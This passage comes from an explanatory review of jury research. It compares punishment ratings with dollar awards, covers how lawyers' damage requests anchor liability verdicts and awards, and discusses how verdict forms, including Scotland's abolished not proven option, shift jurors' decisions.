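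Awards of zero may also make the log scale look better than it is. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have dropped these awards or replaced them with a small number. If they used $1, the gap between $0 and $100,000 on the log scale would be two and a half times the gap between $100,000 and $10 million. Much of the agreement in log dollars could then be agreement about whether to award anything.

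Sunstein and colleagues accept that log awards are fairly predictable, as Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues had found for real juries. They reply that "defendants and plaintiffs live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". That is a good reason to worry about erratic awards, but it also means that the gap between 0.89 and 0.42 partly reflects the size of the disagreements in dollars, rather than how much jurors disagree about the cases.

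### What discussion did to ratings and awards

Members of a synthetic jury never talk to each other, but discussion might bring jurors closer to agreement on how much money is appropriate. Schkade and colleagues tested this with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. They used fifteen personal injury cases, ten of them fuller versions of the Texas stories. In one case, a five-year-old swallowed most of the allergy pills in a bottle with a faulty childproof cap, and an internal memo showed that the manufacturer had chosen to ignore federal safety rules. Jurors read the case and watched a video of an actor reading it aloud, including short closing arguments for both sides.

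Each juror first privately gave either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a dollar award. The jury then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict in the same form, after which the jurors repeated the procedure in the other form. Whether ratings or dollars came first made no significant difference. Juries failed to agree on a dollar award 18% of the time and on a rating 9% of the time. The analysis covers the 401 juries that reached both verdicts.

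| Cases, grouped by size of award | Individuals' rating | Juries' rating | Individuals' award | Juries' award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Lowest five | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

The ratings in the table are means, and each award is the average of the median awards in five cases. Discussion raised ratings in the more serious cases and lowered them in the mild ones, a pattern psychologists call group polarization. Dollar awards rose sharply in the serious cases but had little room to fall in the mild ones, because the median award in three of those five cases was already zero.

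Some juries awarded more than any member had first proposed. Schkade and colleagues report that 21% of verdicts were at least as high as the highest individual award before discussion. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the figure as 27%. In one of Sunstein's examples, jurors whose initial amounts ranged from $200,000 to $10 million settled on $50 million.

Schkade and colleagues attribute the higher awards to harsher moral judgments, magnified by the unbounded scale. But the change in ratings seems too small to explain the increase. Between ratings of 4 and 8, the juries' median award roughly doubled with each extra point, on average. In the five highest cases, ratings rose by 0.3 points, which should have added about 25% to the award, yet awards rose almost fivefold. For 0.3 points to have that effect, each full point would have to multiply the award by about 200.

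Comparing two of the cases also suggests that discussion changed how jurors translated punishment into dollars, as well as how much they wanted to punish. Individuals gave a case about a sailor injured by molten sulphur a mean rating of 5.52 and a median award of $1.5 million. Juries gave the allergy-pill case a lower rating, 5.28, but awarded $4 million.

The shift in awards is still much larger than the shift in ratings when both are measured in standard deviations. In the allergy-pill case, the middle 80% of individual awards ran from $50,000 to $10 million. If log awards follow a bell curve, the rise in the median from $1 million to $4 million was about 0.67 standard deviations on the log scale. The mean rating rose by 0.13 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Whether the rise in awards counts as drift depends on whether the discussion gave jurors relevant reasons to award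 more. Schkade and colleagues say this is hard to judge without an independent standard for the right award.

Discussion did not make the awards more predictable either. When the researchers compared sets of real verdicts the same way as the synthetic ones, the typical correlation was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollars. Among the juries that settled on a rating of 4, labelled "substantial" punishment, the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, and one jury awarded $100 million. The compensation and the size of the firm were the same in every case, so they cannot explain the spread.

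Differences between cases accounted for 53% of the variation in the juries' ratings but 10% of the variation in their dollar awards. Taking logarithms of the awards again removed the gap, raising the 10% to 54%. The consensus on ratings was also weaker than in Texas, where the corresponding correlation was 0.89. The Phoenix juries were half the size of the synthetic ones, and polarization pushed some of their ratings further apart.

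### Bounded ratings are graded judgments too

Punishment ratings from 0 to 6 and dollar awards are both graded judgments, but the ratings scattered less than the awards. The experiments are therefore evidence against asking people for amounts on an unbounded scale without a modulus, not against asking for graded judgments in general. They don't support replacing every score with a yes-or-no verdict, though people could easily cite them for that.

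The experiments also measure noise much better than drift. If an irrelevant remark raised every punishment rating by half a point, the correlation between juries that heard it would not change, because adding the same amount to every answer doesn't affect a correlation. High agreement therefore doesn't show that ratings are resistant to bias. Neither experiment included a misleading remark or a lawyer's damage request. Sunstein (2025), in *Noisy Law*, argues that money and similar scales are likely to produce both noise and susceptibility to anchors. That is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment with different anchors.

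The comparison with yes-or-no verdicts is even less direct. An award of zero amounts to a "no", and the 63 Phoenix juries that gave a punishment rating of 0 almost never awarded any money. Juries can disagree about whether to punish at all. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) describes a related experiment with four real cases in which courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages. Of the mock juries that reached a verdict, 67% voted to award them, though part of that split may reflect differences between the cases. *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book by Sunstein, Hastie and three co-authors, describes two Alabama juries that heard identical cases against BMW before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other none.

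### Criticisms and replies

Jurors in a real trial hear witnesses and opposing lawyers, often for days. The Texas subjects read a brief summary, and the Phoenix jurors watched an actor read a longer one. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that competing accounts of the facts could make real jurors disagree more about how badly a defendant behaved, in which case the experiments overstate the consensus on ratings. The researchers tested only personal injury cases and thought social groups might differ more over civil rights violations.

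Real jurors also have numbers these subjects lacked, including the lawyer's request and a compensatory award they chose themselves. Sunstein and colleagues note that such numbers might make awards more predictable if everyone knows which one the jury will use. The awards would still be arbitrary if that number was arbitrary. The scatter in the experiments is therefore a poor guide to the scatter in real awards, which could be larger or smaller.

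Exxon funded both experiments while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers disclosed the funding and stated that the company bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. Feigenson, who reviewed the 2002 book that collects about twenty of the group's experiments, refused to prejudge it on the basis of its sponsor. Feigenson generally accepted that the experiments showed real departures from good decision-making, but criticized the book for presenting them in a slanted way and saying too little about punitive damages in real trials.

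Feigenson also objects that the book judges juries by how well they deter harmful conduct and ignores retribution, another purpose of punitive damages. This objection has little bearing on the comparison between ratings and dollars, because even a jury that wants to express the community's outrage needs a way to do so that would lead another jury to roughly the same result. Sunstein now treats retribution as central, at least in describing how people think. *The outrage heuristic* calls people "intuitive retributivists" and reports that their awards did not change with the probability that a wrongdoer would escape detection. Sunstein still regards the resulting punishments as mistaken from a utilitarian point of view.

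*The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein's overview of the earlier experiments, is less precise than the original account about differences between men and women. Sunstein writes that dollar awards are too noisy for researchers to show a systematic difference, but in the Texas experiment women gave significantly higher awards than men when the researchers measured them in log dollars. An irrelevant cue might also raise awards consistently, and a researcher who compared only average dollar amounts could miss the effect.

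## The effect of damage requests on liability and on the amount awarded

In many American courtrooms, the plaintiff's lawyer suggests a damages figure to jurors before they choose their own. Some trial lawyers believe that the more they ask for, the more they get. Others think a request has to pass a "straight-face test", because jurors who find the figure ridiculous may stop trusting the lawyer and decide for the defendant. A large request might therefore raise the award if the plaintiff wins, but also make a win less likely. Comparing the two effects directly requires an experiment in which jurors decide both liability and damages.

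### One trial with six sets of arguments

John Campbell, Bernard Chao, Christopher Robertson and David Yokum published such an experiment in 2016. Their mock jurors followed a shortened medical malpractice trial in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million in noneconomic damages. The defence either suggested that any award should be only $50,000, ignored the request, or attacked it as outrageous and argued that the plaintiff's whole case was not credible. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of the six combinations, and each juror decided both liability and damages.

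The higher request greatly increased the awards and slightly reduced findings of liability, so each group of lawyers was partly right. Because the same jurors gave both answers, based on the same evidence and request, this experiment is a much closer comparison of amounts and verdicts than the experiments on punishment ratings.

Comparing liability verdicts with damage awards doesn't isolate the effect of the answer's form, because liability and damages are different questions. Isolating that effect would require asking some jurors for an amount and others whether the plaintiff should receive more than $500,000.

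The $5 million request slightly reduced the share of jurors who found the doctor liable. If it had only made the plaintiff's case seem stronger, that share should have risen. The researchers attribute the fall to lost credibility, which may have weakened jurors' impression of the case or raised their cutoff for finding liability. The small net effect could also combine two larger, opposite effects, if the request made some jurors more sympathetic to the plaintiff and others more suspicious.

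Many defence lawyers avoid proposing a sum because they fear jurors will take it as an admission of fault. In this experiment, the $50,000 counter-offer did not make jurors more likely to find liability. According to ALFA International's *Anchors Away* (2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, the counter-offer reduced the award by 43% compared with ignoring damages, and by 76% compared with attacking the plaintiff's figure without offering another. If those percentages describe the same set of cases, awards were more than twice as high when the defence attacked the plaintiff's figure as when it ignored damages. The reductions probably come mainly from trials with the $250,000 request, because the researchers found no defence that effectively countered the $5 million one. ALFA International also lists two earlier studies with conflicting results on whether a defence figure lowers awards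 at all.

### What a large request is worth to the plaintiff

The researchers combined the two effects into the expected value of the case:

expected value = probability of a liability verdict × average award when the defendant is liable

For example, a plaintiff with a 50% chance of winning and an average award of $400,000 has a case worth $200,000. If a larger request reduced the chance to 45% but doubled the average award, the case would be worth $360,000. In the malpractice experiment, the plaintiff likewise did better on average by asking for $5 million, because the larger awards more than made up for the lost liability verdicts.

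*Time is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017), a later study by three of the same researchers, tested damage requests on 732 people in an online experiment with a video of a trial. Mock jurors who heard no request awarded an average of $473,000, and those who heard a request for $5 million awarded an average of $1.9 million, according to the State Bar of Montana's *Jury Economics*. A request that quadruples the average award reduces the plaintiff's expected award only if it cuts the chance of winning to less than a quarter of what it was, for example from 50% to below 12.5%.

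With some assumptions, we can also convert the rise in awards to standard deviations. The median award without a request was $225,000, less than half the mean. If the natural logs of the awards followed a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 1.2. A fourfold increase adds 1.39 to the natural log, or about 1.1 standard deviations, if the request multiplied every award by the same factor. A fall in liability verdicts from 50% to 45% converts to only 0.11 standard deviations. The large request in the 2016 experiment had a small effect on liability, presumably much closer to 0.11 standard deviations than to 1.1.

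However, expected value exaggerates the contrast between the effects on liability and on the award. A plaintiff with a 50% chance of winning can at most double it, whereas an award can rise fourfold or fortyfold. Even if a request changed jurors' opinions on fault and on money equally, the change in the award would often affect expected value more, because dollar amounts have no upper limit. Expected value also matters more to a law firm with hundreds of cases than to an injured person with one, who may prefer a better chance of a smaller sum.

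Averaging awards only over jurors who find liability can create a misleading increase. Suppose a large request leads a few sceptical jurors to reject liability when they would otherwise have found it and awarded very little. The average rises even though no remaining juror has changed their award. If the share of jurors finding liability falls from 50% to 45%, the same total is divided among nine-tenths as many jurors, so this effect can raise the average by at most 11% and could not produce a fourfold increase.

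The size of the liability effect also depends on whether we count jurors or juries. Campbell, Chao, Robertson and Yokum formed mock juries by combining each person's answers with those of eleven randomly chosen others. If at least seven of twelve jurors must vote for liability, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, the jury finds liability 39% of the time. If each juror's chance falls to 45%, the jury's falls to 26%, so a drop of five points among jurors becomes a drop of nearly thirteen among juries, even without discussion. Real jurors talk to each other before voting, and discussion changed awards considerably in the Phoenix experiment, so a simulation is an uncertain guide to the effect on either liability or awards.

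### When the verdict moved and the award did not

Lawyers can request damages as a lump sum or as a rate for each hour or day of suffering, which is called a per diem request. Campbell and colleagues surveyed 51 US jurisdictions and found that the rules on both kinds vary widely. Some courts forbid per diem arguments because they fear that a modest daily rate will lead jurors to an enormous total.

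The experiment did not confirm that fear. Large lump-sum requests raised awards, as before, but per diem requests of a similar size had no detectable effect on awards. Per diem requests did increase liability verdicts, which raised the expected value of the case.

This is the opposite of what the hypothesis about graded and yes-or-no answers predicts. It also looks like real drift in the verdict, because how a lawyer calculates the value of pain has no bearing on whether the defendant was at fault. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a per diem argument may help because it lets the plaintiff explain where a large figure comes from, whereas requesting millions without a calculation makes the lawyer look greedy.

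The lack of an effect on awards should be treated with caution, because dollar amounts vary so widely that an experiment can easily miss a moderate shift. Another experiment did find that some per diem requests raise awards. In that experiment, reported in *All anchors are not created equal*, 180 community members read about an injured plaintiff and a defendant who was already liable. They received either no request for damages or one of four requests with about the same total: $175,000, or $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month for two years. Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* adds that the plaintiff had hurt their back in a rear-end collision and took two years to recover. The researchers had first asked people to value the case without guidance, and chose $175,000 as a moderately high figure that jurors would not dismiss.

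Both the lump sum and the hourly rate led to higher awards than the monthly rate or no request. If jurors had simply drifted towards the number they heard, the $10 hourly rate should have produced the lowest awards. They must have converted the rate into a total, or thought $10 was reasonable for an hour of severe pain. Awards also varied more after the hourly request than after the monthly one, perhaps because some jurors multiplied the rate out and others guessed. Jurors rated the parties and their lawyers the same in every group, so there is no sign that the hourly rate worked by making the plaintiff more likeable.

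It can't settle whether per diem requests affect verdicts, because liability was not in question. Only the 2017 experiment provides evidence of that effect, and another team would need to repeat it before we could rely on it much. Still, the 2017 experiment shows that a damage request can affect a verdict through the reasons a lawyer gives for it, even when the amount requested has no obvious effect on the award.

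### A request for money and the probability of causation

*The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, a Law Project article for lawyers, describes an often-cited experiment on damage requests that Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein published in 1996. Fifty-six mock jurors read about a woman who said that her birth control pill had caused her ovarian cancer. She was suing the health maintenance organisation (a company that provides both insurance and care) that had prescribed it. Everyone read the same case except for the amount she requested, which was $100, $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion.

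| Request | Average award | Award as a share of the request |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $992 | 992% |
| $20,000 | $36,316 | 182% |
| $5 million | $442,413 | 8.8% |
| $1 billion | $488,942 | 0.05% |

The jurors also judged how likely it was that the defendant had caused the injury. Their average answer was 26.4% after a low request and 43.9% after a high one. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* gives the requests as $20,000 and $5 million.

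The Law Project concludes that jurors considered the defendant more liable when the plaintiff asked for more. But the jurors rated causation on a scale from 1% to 100%, which is a graded judgment and not a verdict. Causation is also only one part of liability, since a juror who is sure the pill caused the cancer may still think nobody was careless in prescribing it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the hypothesis that yes-or-no verdicts drift less than graded judgments.

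This result counts against the claim that damage requests affect only the final step, in which jurors turn an opinion into dollars. The request was in dollars, but it changed an answer that jurors gave as a percentage, about the cause of the cancer. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that anchors from a different dimension have weaker effects or none. The request therefore seems more likely to have changed what jurors thought about the cause than to have raised the percentage merely by being a large number.

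The effect of such a change on verdicts depends on how widely individual answers varied. A juror who follows the civil standard of proof should accept causation only if its probability seems above 50%, and both averages are below that. If the answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, about 17% of jurors would exceed 50% after the low request and 40% after the high one. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the shares would be about 1% and 27%. In either case, a 17.5-point shift in the average could change many verdicts, though the experiment did not collect any.

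Jurors did not think the woman had suffered more when she asked for more money. They considered plaintiffs with high requests more selfish, but still awarded them more. Jurors may have had a stable impression of the suffering but no firm idea of how much money it was worth. The results are harder to explain if high requests raised awards by making the injury seem worse.

Chapman and Bornstein's 1996 result seems to conflict with the 2016 malpractice experiment, in which a higher request slightly reduced findings of liability. The cases were different, and the defence attacked the request in some versions of the malpractice trial. The 1996 experiment had only about 14 people for each request, if the groups were equal. That is far too few to be confident about the size of the change, or even its direction, in other cases. The malpractice experiment is the better guide to verdicts because its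 participants were asked to give them.

A second experiment by Chapman and Bornstein tested the reverse influence, that of evidence about causation on the amount awarded. Such evidence should affect only liability. They gave 162 mock jurors the same kind of case, with evidence that put the probability of causation at either 10% or 90%. Jurors awarded an average of $300,000 at 10% and $600,000 at 90%, although the woman's illness was equally serious in both versions. If jurors had consistently scaled awards in proportion to the probability, the second figure would have been nine times the first. Those who saw the stronger evidence felt more hostile towards the defendant, which The Law Project gives as the likely reason for the higher awards.

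### Requests too large to believe

An absurdly high request might not help the plaintiff even in the amount awarded. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a dispute about whether such a request has a boomerang effect, damaging the plaintiff's credibility and leading to a lower award. They name Marti and Wissler (2000) among the researchers who have argued that it does, but they also cite Marti and Wissler's work as evidence that awards can keep rising with the request even when it is outlandishly high.

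Both findings could be correct, because they involve different comparisons. For example, awards might average $200,000 after a modest request, $600,000 after a large one and $500,000 after an absurd one. The absurd request raises awards compared with the modest one, but it still backfires, because the plaintiff would have received more with the large one. The 2016 malpractice experiment could not have found such a peak, because it tested only two requests and finding a peak requires at least three.

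Chapman and Bornstein tested four requests, and the average award levelled off at the high end without falling. When the request rose 250-fold, from $20,000 to $5 million, the average award rose about twelvefold. When the request rose another 200-fold, to $1 billion, the average award rose by only 11%. With such small groups, a moderate decline at the top could have gone unnoticed, but the plaintiff who asked for $1 billion was clearly awarded much more than the one who asked for $20,000.

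A large request could also make jurors less likely to find liability while still raising the award when they do. Jurors who are determined to compensate someone may use even a ridiculous figure as a reference point, whereas those who doubt the case may see it as one more reason to reject it. This matters more as requests grow. Jury consultants report in a State Bar of Montana article that requests for hundreds of millions or billions of dollars were rare a decade earlier and now seem common in their practice. The small drop in liability verdicts at $5 million may not reliably predict the effect of a $500 million request.

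Professional judges have also rejected a number in a yes-or-no ruling and then drifted towards it when setting an award. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 judges a case about a person hit by a truck with faulty brakes. In one version, the defendant asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the damages fell short of the required $75,000 minimum. The Law Project reports that 97.7% of the judges refused, since the injuries were obviously worth more. Yet those judges then awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw the motion.

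That was an easy ruling, so we can learn little from it about how a number affects close ones. But it shows why an evaluator's rejection of a figure is poor evidence that the figure had no effect. In another experiment, 265 judges decided an injury case after an imagined settlement conference, and the law required them to disregard what they had learned there. They awarded an average of $2.2 million if they knew that the plaintiff had demanded $10 million, and $808,000 if they didn't know how much the plaintiff had demanded.

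### What the pooled studies can and cannot compare

Experiments on damage requests differ in their cases, amounts and subjects, so an average across many of them is useful. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants. The anchors included lawyers' requests, prosecutors' demands, legal limits on damages and other numbers that might influence a decision.

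The meta-analysis reports two averages because the studies used two designs. In studies that compared people who saw an anchor with a control group who saw none, the average difference was 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, it was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12). If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw an anchor gave a more extreme answer than about 72% of the control group, and the typical person who saw a high anchor gave a higher answer than about 82% of those who saw a low one.

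One would expect the second design to give larger effects, because a low anchor pulls answers down, a high one pulls them up, and the comparison includes both shifts. Bystranowski and colleagues add that people in a control group may think of their own anchors, which makes their answers more varied and reduces the standardised difference. The higher average is therefore not a better estimate of how much one lawyer's request changes an award. Both averages may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published.

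*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers anchoring in every field, not just law, and its average effect is 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect remained large after correction for extensive publication bias. However, about 94% of the variation among its results reflects real differences between studies, so the effect of a particular anchor may differ considerably from the average. Effects were smaller in studies that offered incentives for accuracy or tried to reduce anchoring.

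Neither meta-analysis can compare amounts with verdicts, because both pool only numerical answers. They show that these answers shift reliably, but they have no matching average for verdicts. The 0.91 from legal studies is a poor comparison for the small liability effect in the malpractice experiment, because it averages many kinds of case and the liability effect comes from one. Studies that record both answers from the same people would be a much better basis for a pooled comparison.

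Bystranowski and colleagues planned to compare two kinds of graded answer. Based on scale distortion theory and the outrage model, they predicted that anchors would have less effect on a closed scale, such as a prison term within a legal range, than on an open one, such as an award without a limit. Their summary of results reports preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor may matter, but it does not list the type of scale with them. The meta-analysis is therefore not good evidence that closed scales protect against anchoring.

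Even a clear difference between closed and open scales would be hard to interpret, because most closed scales in this research come from criminal cases and most open ones from civil cases. The purpose of the decision and the unit, months or dollars, therefore differ along with the type of scale. Prison terms can drift. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack that The Law Project describes, 52 young judges threw dice, which the researchers had rigged, to find out what sentence the prosecutor wanted for a thief. Judges who threw a low number gave an average of five months, and those who threw a high number gave an average of eight.

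A legal limit on damages also gives jurors and judges a number to start from. The Law Project reports that New York judges awarded $100,000 for a car crash victim's pain when nobody mentioned a limit, and $250,000 when they learned of a $750,000 limit. An upper limit prevents answers above it, but it can thus also cause drift if evaluators treat it as a reference point.

### What real juries did with the requests

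Mock jurors may be unusually easy to influence because they have so little other information. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011) used the recorded deliberations of real Arizona juries, in 31 cases with 33 plaintiffs, to examine how jurors reacted to the sums that plaintiffs' lawyers requested and defence lawyers conceded.

The jurors were more critical of requests for pain and suffering than of requests in categories with more objective evidence, and the pain and suffering requests influenced them less. This is surprising if anchors work because people lack other information. A juror can check a request for lost earnings against pay slips but has nothing comparable for a year of pain, so we might expect the request for pain to have more influence.

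The explanation may be that a request's apparent influence differs from the drift it causes. An $80,000 request for medical expenses often summarises bills that jurors have already seen, and an award close to $80,000 may reflect those bills. In that case, the lawyer's figure looks influential but has caused no drift. A $2 million request for pain summarises little such evidence. Jurors could give it less weight and still drift further from the award they would have chosen without it.

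Jurors' criticism of a damage request is also weak evidence that they resisted its influence. Chapman and Bornstein's subjects thought less of plaintiffs who asked for more, but still awarded them more. In a German experiment that The Law Project describes, 15 of 16 judges called a computer science student's suggested prison sentence irrelevant to their decision, but those who heard 34 months gave longer sentences on average than those who heard 12. With only 16 judges, the size of that difference is very uncertain. The larger experiments on settlement demands and rejected motions also suggest that people have trouble discounting a number they have heard.

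Diamond and colleagues could not assign requests to cases at random. Lawyers usually ask for more when an injury is worse, which would make awards rise with requests even if jurors ignored the requests. A lawyer might also ask for more because the jury seems unsympathetic, which would make requests look less effective than they are. Recordings can show which arguments jurors used, but not what the same jury would have awarded if the lawyer had asked for a different amount.

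The sample also included only cases in which the jury awarded damages. If an outrageous request led jurors to find for the defendant, the case would not appear. The study therefore can't show whether large requests make jurors less likely to find the defendant liable, the effect that would most concern a plaintiff's lawyer.

Leaving out defence verdicts can also distort the results for awards. Suppose there are 50 strong cases, each worth $400,000 if the plaintiff wins, and 50 weak ones, each worth $200,000. With modest requests, juries find liability in 40 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, so the average award is about $333,000. If large requests have no effect on the award in any case but halve the number of weak cases that succeed, the average rises to $360,000. A researcher who saw only the successful cases would wrongly conclude that large requests increase awards by 8%.

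Changes in the law could provide a better field test. The Doctors Company's *First Quarter 2026* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania bill, introduced in October 2025, that would let lawyers propose lump sums or formulas for noneconomic damages in closing arguments. If such a rule took effect, researchers could compare trials before and after the change with trials in a state whose rules stayed the same. They would need to include cases that plaintiffs lost and check whether lawyers began taking different cases to trial once they could name a sum.

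## Verdict forms, case order and drift in yes-or-no decisions

A lawyer's damage request can multiply an award while hardly affecting the liability verdict, but other irrelevant influences can change verdicts. People answer yes or no differently depending on which options the form lists, how many questions it asks, and which cases they have just decided. Unlike a damage request, none of these influences is a number that an evaluator could adopt as an answer, so studies of them can show that verdicts drift, but not whether verdicts drift as much as dollar awards do after an anchor.

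### Adding an option to the form

Jurors in a homicide trial may have to choose among several degrees of guilt, such as manslaughter and murder. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments in which people's choices depended on which other options were available, which would not happen if they simply compared the facts with the legal definitions. People favoured an option more when it lay between two others than when it was the most extreme one available (compromise). They also favoured an option more when the list included a similar but clearly worse one (contrast). In an experiment on homicide verdicts, adding an extreme option changed how people chose among the rest.

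Suppose a verdict form offers manslaughter and murder, and the court adds aggravated murder. Ordinary murder is now the middle option, so the compromise effect should make jurors more likely to choose it, although the killing is the same. In the cutoff model, the new option should only add a cutoff at the top of the scale, between murder and aggravated murder. But the compromise effect implies that the cutoff between manslaughter and murder also moves down.

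An extra verdict option could also change jurors' impression of the case. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, describe the story model, in which jurors build an account of what happened and then match it to the available verdicts. If they see the options only at the end, an extra one can change which verdict they choose but not their account. But jurors who know from the start that aggravated murder is a possible verdict may take this as a sign that the killing was especially bad, and interpret the evidence accordingly.

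### Two verdicts or three

Until 2026, Scottish criminal juries had a middle option called "not proven". It was an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty", so offering it should not have changed how many jurors wanted to convict. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) tested this with 64 mock juries and 969 participants, of whom 863 deliberated. Each jury watched an hour-long video of a rape trial or an assault trial. Half of the juries could choose between guilty and not guilty, and the other half could also choose not proven. The researchers also varied jury size and whether the jury had to be unanimous.

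Jurors gave their own opinions before and after discussing the case:

| Verdict favoured | Two verdicts, before | Three verdicts, before | Two verdicts, after | Three verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 38% | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| Not guilty | 62% | 23% | 69% | 14% |
| Not proven | Not offered | 50% | Not offered | 65% |

Jurors who could choose "not proven" mostly used it in place of "not guilty". This is not drift, since jurors with two verdicts had no other way to acquit. Support for conviction also fell, which is drift, and the fall was already present before deliberation began. The drop from 38% to 28% is about a quarter of a standard deviation on the common scale for verdicts and amounts.

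The third verdict probably changed the jurors' cutoff rather than their estimates of guilt. Many jurors thought that not proven was the right verdict for someone who was probably guilty but whom the prosecution had not proved guilty to the required standard. When there are only two verdicts, the law still requires jurors to acquit such a person, but some apparently convict, perhaps because "not guilty" sounds like a declaration of innocence. A researcher could check this by also asking jurors how likely it was that the accused had committed the crime. If their estimates were the same with two verdicts and with three, the third verdict must have changed the amount of proof they required.

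The verdicts of whole juries did not show the same pattern. Three of the 32 two-verdict juries convicted, as did four of the 32 three-verdict juries. The Scottish Government had expected no significant difference, because groups of 32 juries can reveal only very large effects. Three-verdict juries chose not proven in 24 of their 26 acquittals. In real Scottish courts, not proven made up only 17% of acquittals in 2017–18, although the share was 35% in cases of rape and attempted rape. The researchers had chosen finely balanced evidence, which makes a middle option more attractive than it would be in most trials.

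If a third verdict moves the cutoff, its effect should be largest in close cases. A 2008 experiment by Hope and colleagues, reviewed by the Scottish Government, seems to fit this prediction. They gave 28 small juries an assault case with strong, moderate or weak evidence. Overall, 35% of jurors favoured conviction with two verdicts and 22% with three, but the number of verdicts was associated with jurors' choices only when the evidence was moderate. However, there were only about five juries for each combination of evidence and verdict options. The larger Scottish study does not clearly support the prediction. Before deliberation, the third verdict lowered support for conviction by 12 points in the assault trial and 9 points in the rape trial, although jurors were more evenly divided in the rape trial.

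*The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (Jackson, Curley and colleagues, 2024) combined ten mock trials with 1,778 jurors. The odds that a juror would convict were about 40% lower with three verdicts available than with two, a difference equivalent to 0.28 standard deviations. In a case where half the jurors would convict under the two-verdict system, a third verdict would reduce that share to 37.5%. Pooling the trials was useful because several of the smaller experiments had found no significant effect on their own. But the ten trials probably include the two from the Scottish Government's study, which would account for nearly half of the jurors. If so, the pooled figure does not independently confirm that study's result.

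Scotland abolished its third verdict, not proven, through the Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025), which became law on 30 October 2025. The Scottish Government's *The not proven verdict and related reforms* confirms that the verdict has been unavailable in new criminal trials since 1 January 2026. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*, the change covers jury trials in which the indictment had not been read to the jury before that date. At the same time, Scotland raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of the 15 jurors to ten.

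The two reforms push conviction rates in opposite directions. Suppose that half of all jurors would vote guilty in a three-verdict trial, and that they vote independently. A simple majority of 15 would convict 50% of the time. If removing not proven has the effect Jackson and colleagues estimate, support for a guilty verdict rises to 62.5% of jurors and the conviction rate to 84%. Requiring ten votes brings the conviction rate back to 48%. Real jurors influence one another, so these figures are not forecasts. But they show that a stable conviction rate after both reforms would not prove that the number of verdicts had no effect. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* also announces measures to allow more detailed research on jury deliberations, which could show how jurors talk about doubt when they have only two verdicts.

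### Splitting a verdict into separate questions

A court can also change how many questions jurors answer while keeping the final options the same. With a general verdict, jurors give only their conclusion, such as "guilty" or "liable". With a special verdict, such as California's negligence form, they answer separate questions and the judge applies the law to their answers. Courts can also ask jurors for a general verdict along with answers to written questions, known as interrogatories. Sood (2023), in *Reaching a Verdict*, calls this combination a special verdict as well, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether the jury or the judge makes the final decision.

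American criminal courts mostly use general verdicts. In the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of a blood-testing company, the jurors got nearly forty pages of legal instructions and a verdict form with no steps to follow. Sood recounts how the jurors had a court official photocopy one juror's handmade worksheet, which listed what the prosecution had to prove for each charge and in effect served as a set of interrogatories.

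In theory, separate questions could help either side. Suppose a plaintiff must prove three independent facts, and a juror thinks each is 70% likely. On a special form, the juror answers yes three times and the plaintiff wins. On a general form, the same juror might consider the claim as a whole, which has only a 34% chance of being true (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and find for the defendant. But if the juror thinks the three facts are 90%, 80% and 40% likely, the plaintiff loses on a special form because the juror answers no to the third question. On a general form, the same juror may go by a favourable overall impression and find for the plaintiff.

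Experiments give more support to the idea that separate questions help defendants. Greene and Bornstein describe a product liability experiment by Schmidt and Diamond in which mock jurors with a general form were nearly twice as likely to favour the plaintiff. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) reports two further experiments on a claim of defamation, meaning a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In one, 267 people read a case summary, and those who gave a general verdict found for the plaintiff more often than those who gave a special verdict. In the other, 292 people heard a mock trial and deliberated in groups. The general form again produced more verdicts for the plaintiff, but jurors with the special form were also asked for their reasons, so the separate questions may not explain the whole difference.

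Wiggins and Breckler had got a different result in 1990, also with a defamation case. Their mock jurors watched a video of a trial and either gave a general verdict or answered separate questions, such as whether the statement had injured the plaintiff. The verdict form had no effect on liability, but jurors who answered the separate questions awarded significantly more compensation. The hypothesis about graded and yes-or-no answers predicts this pattern.

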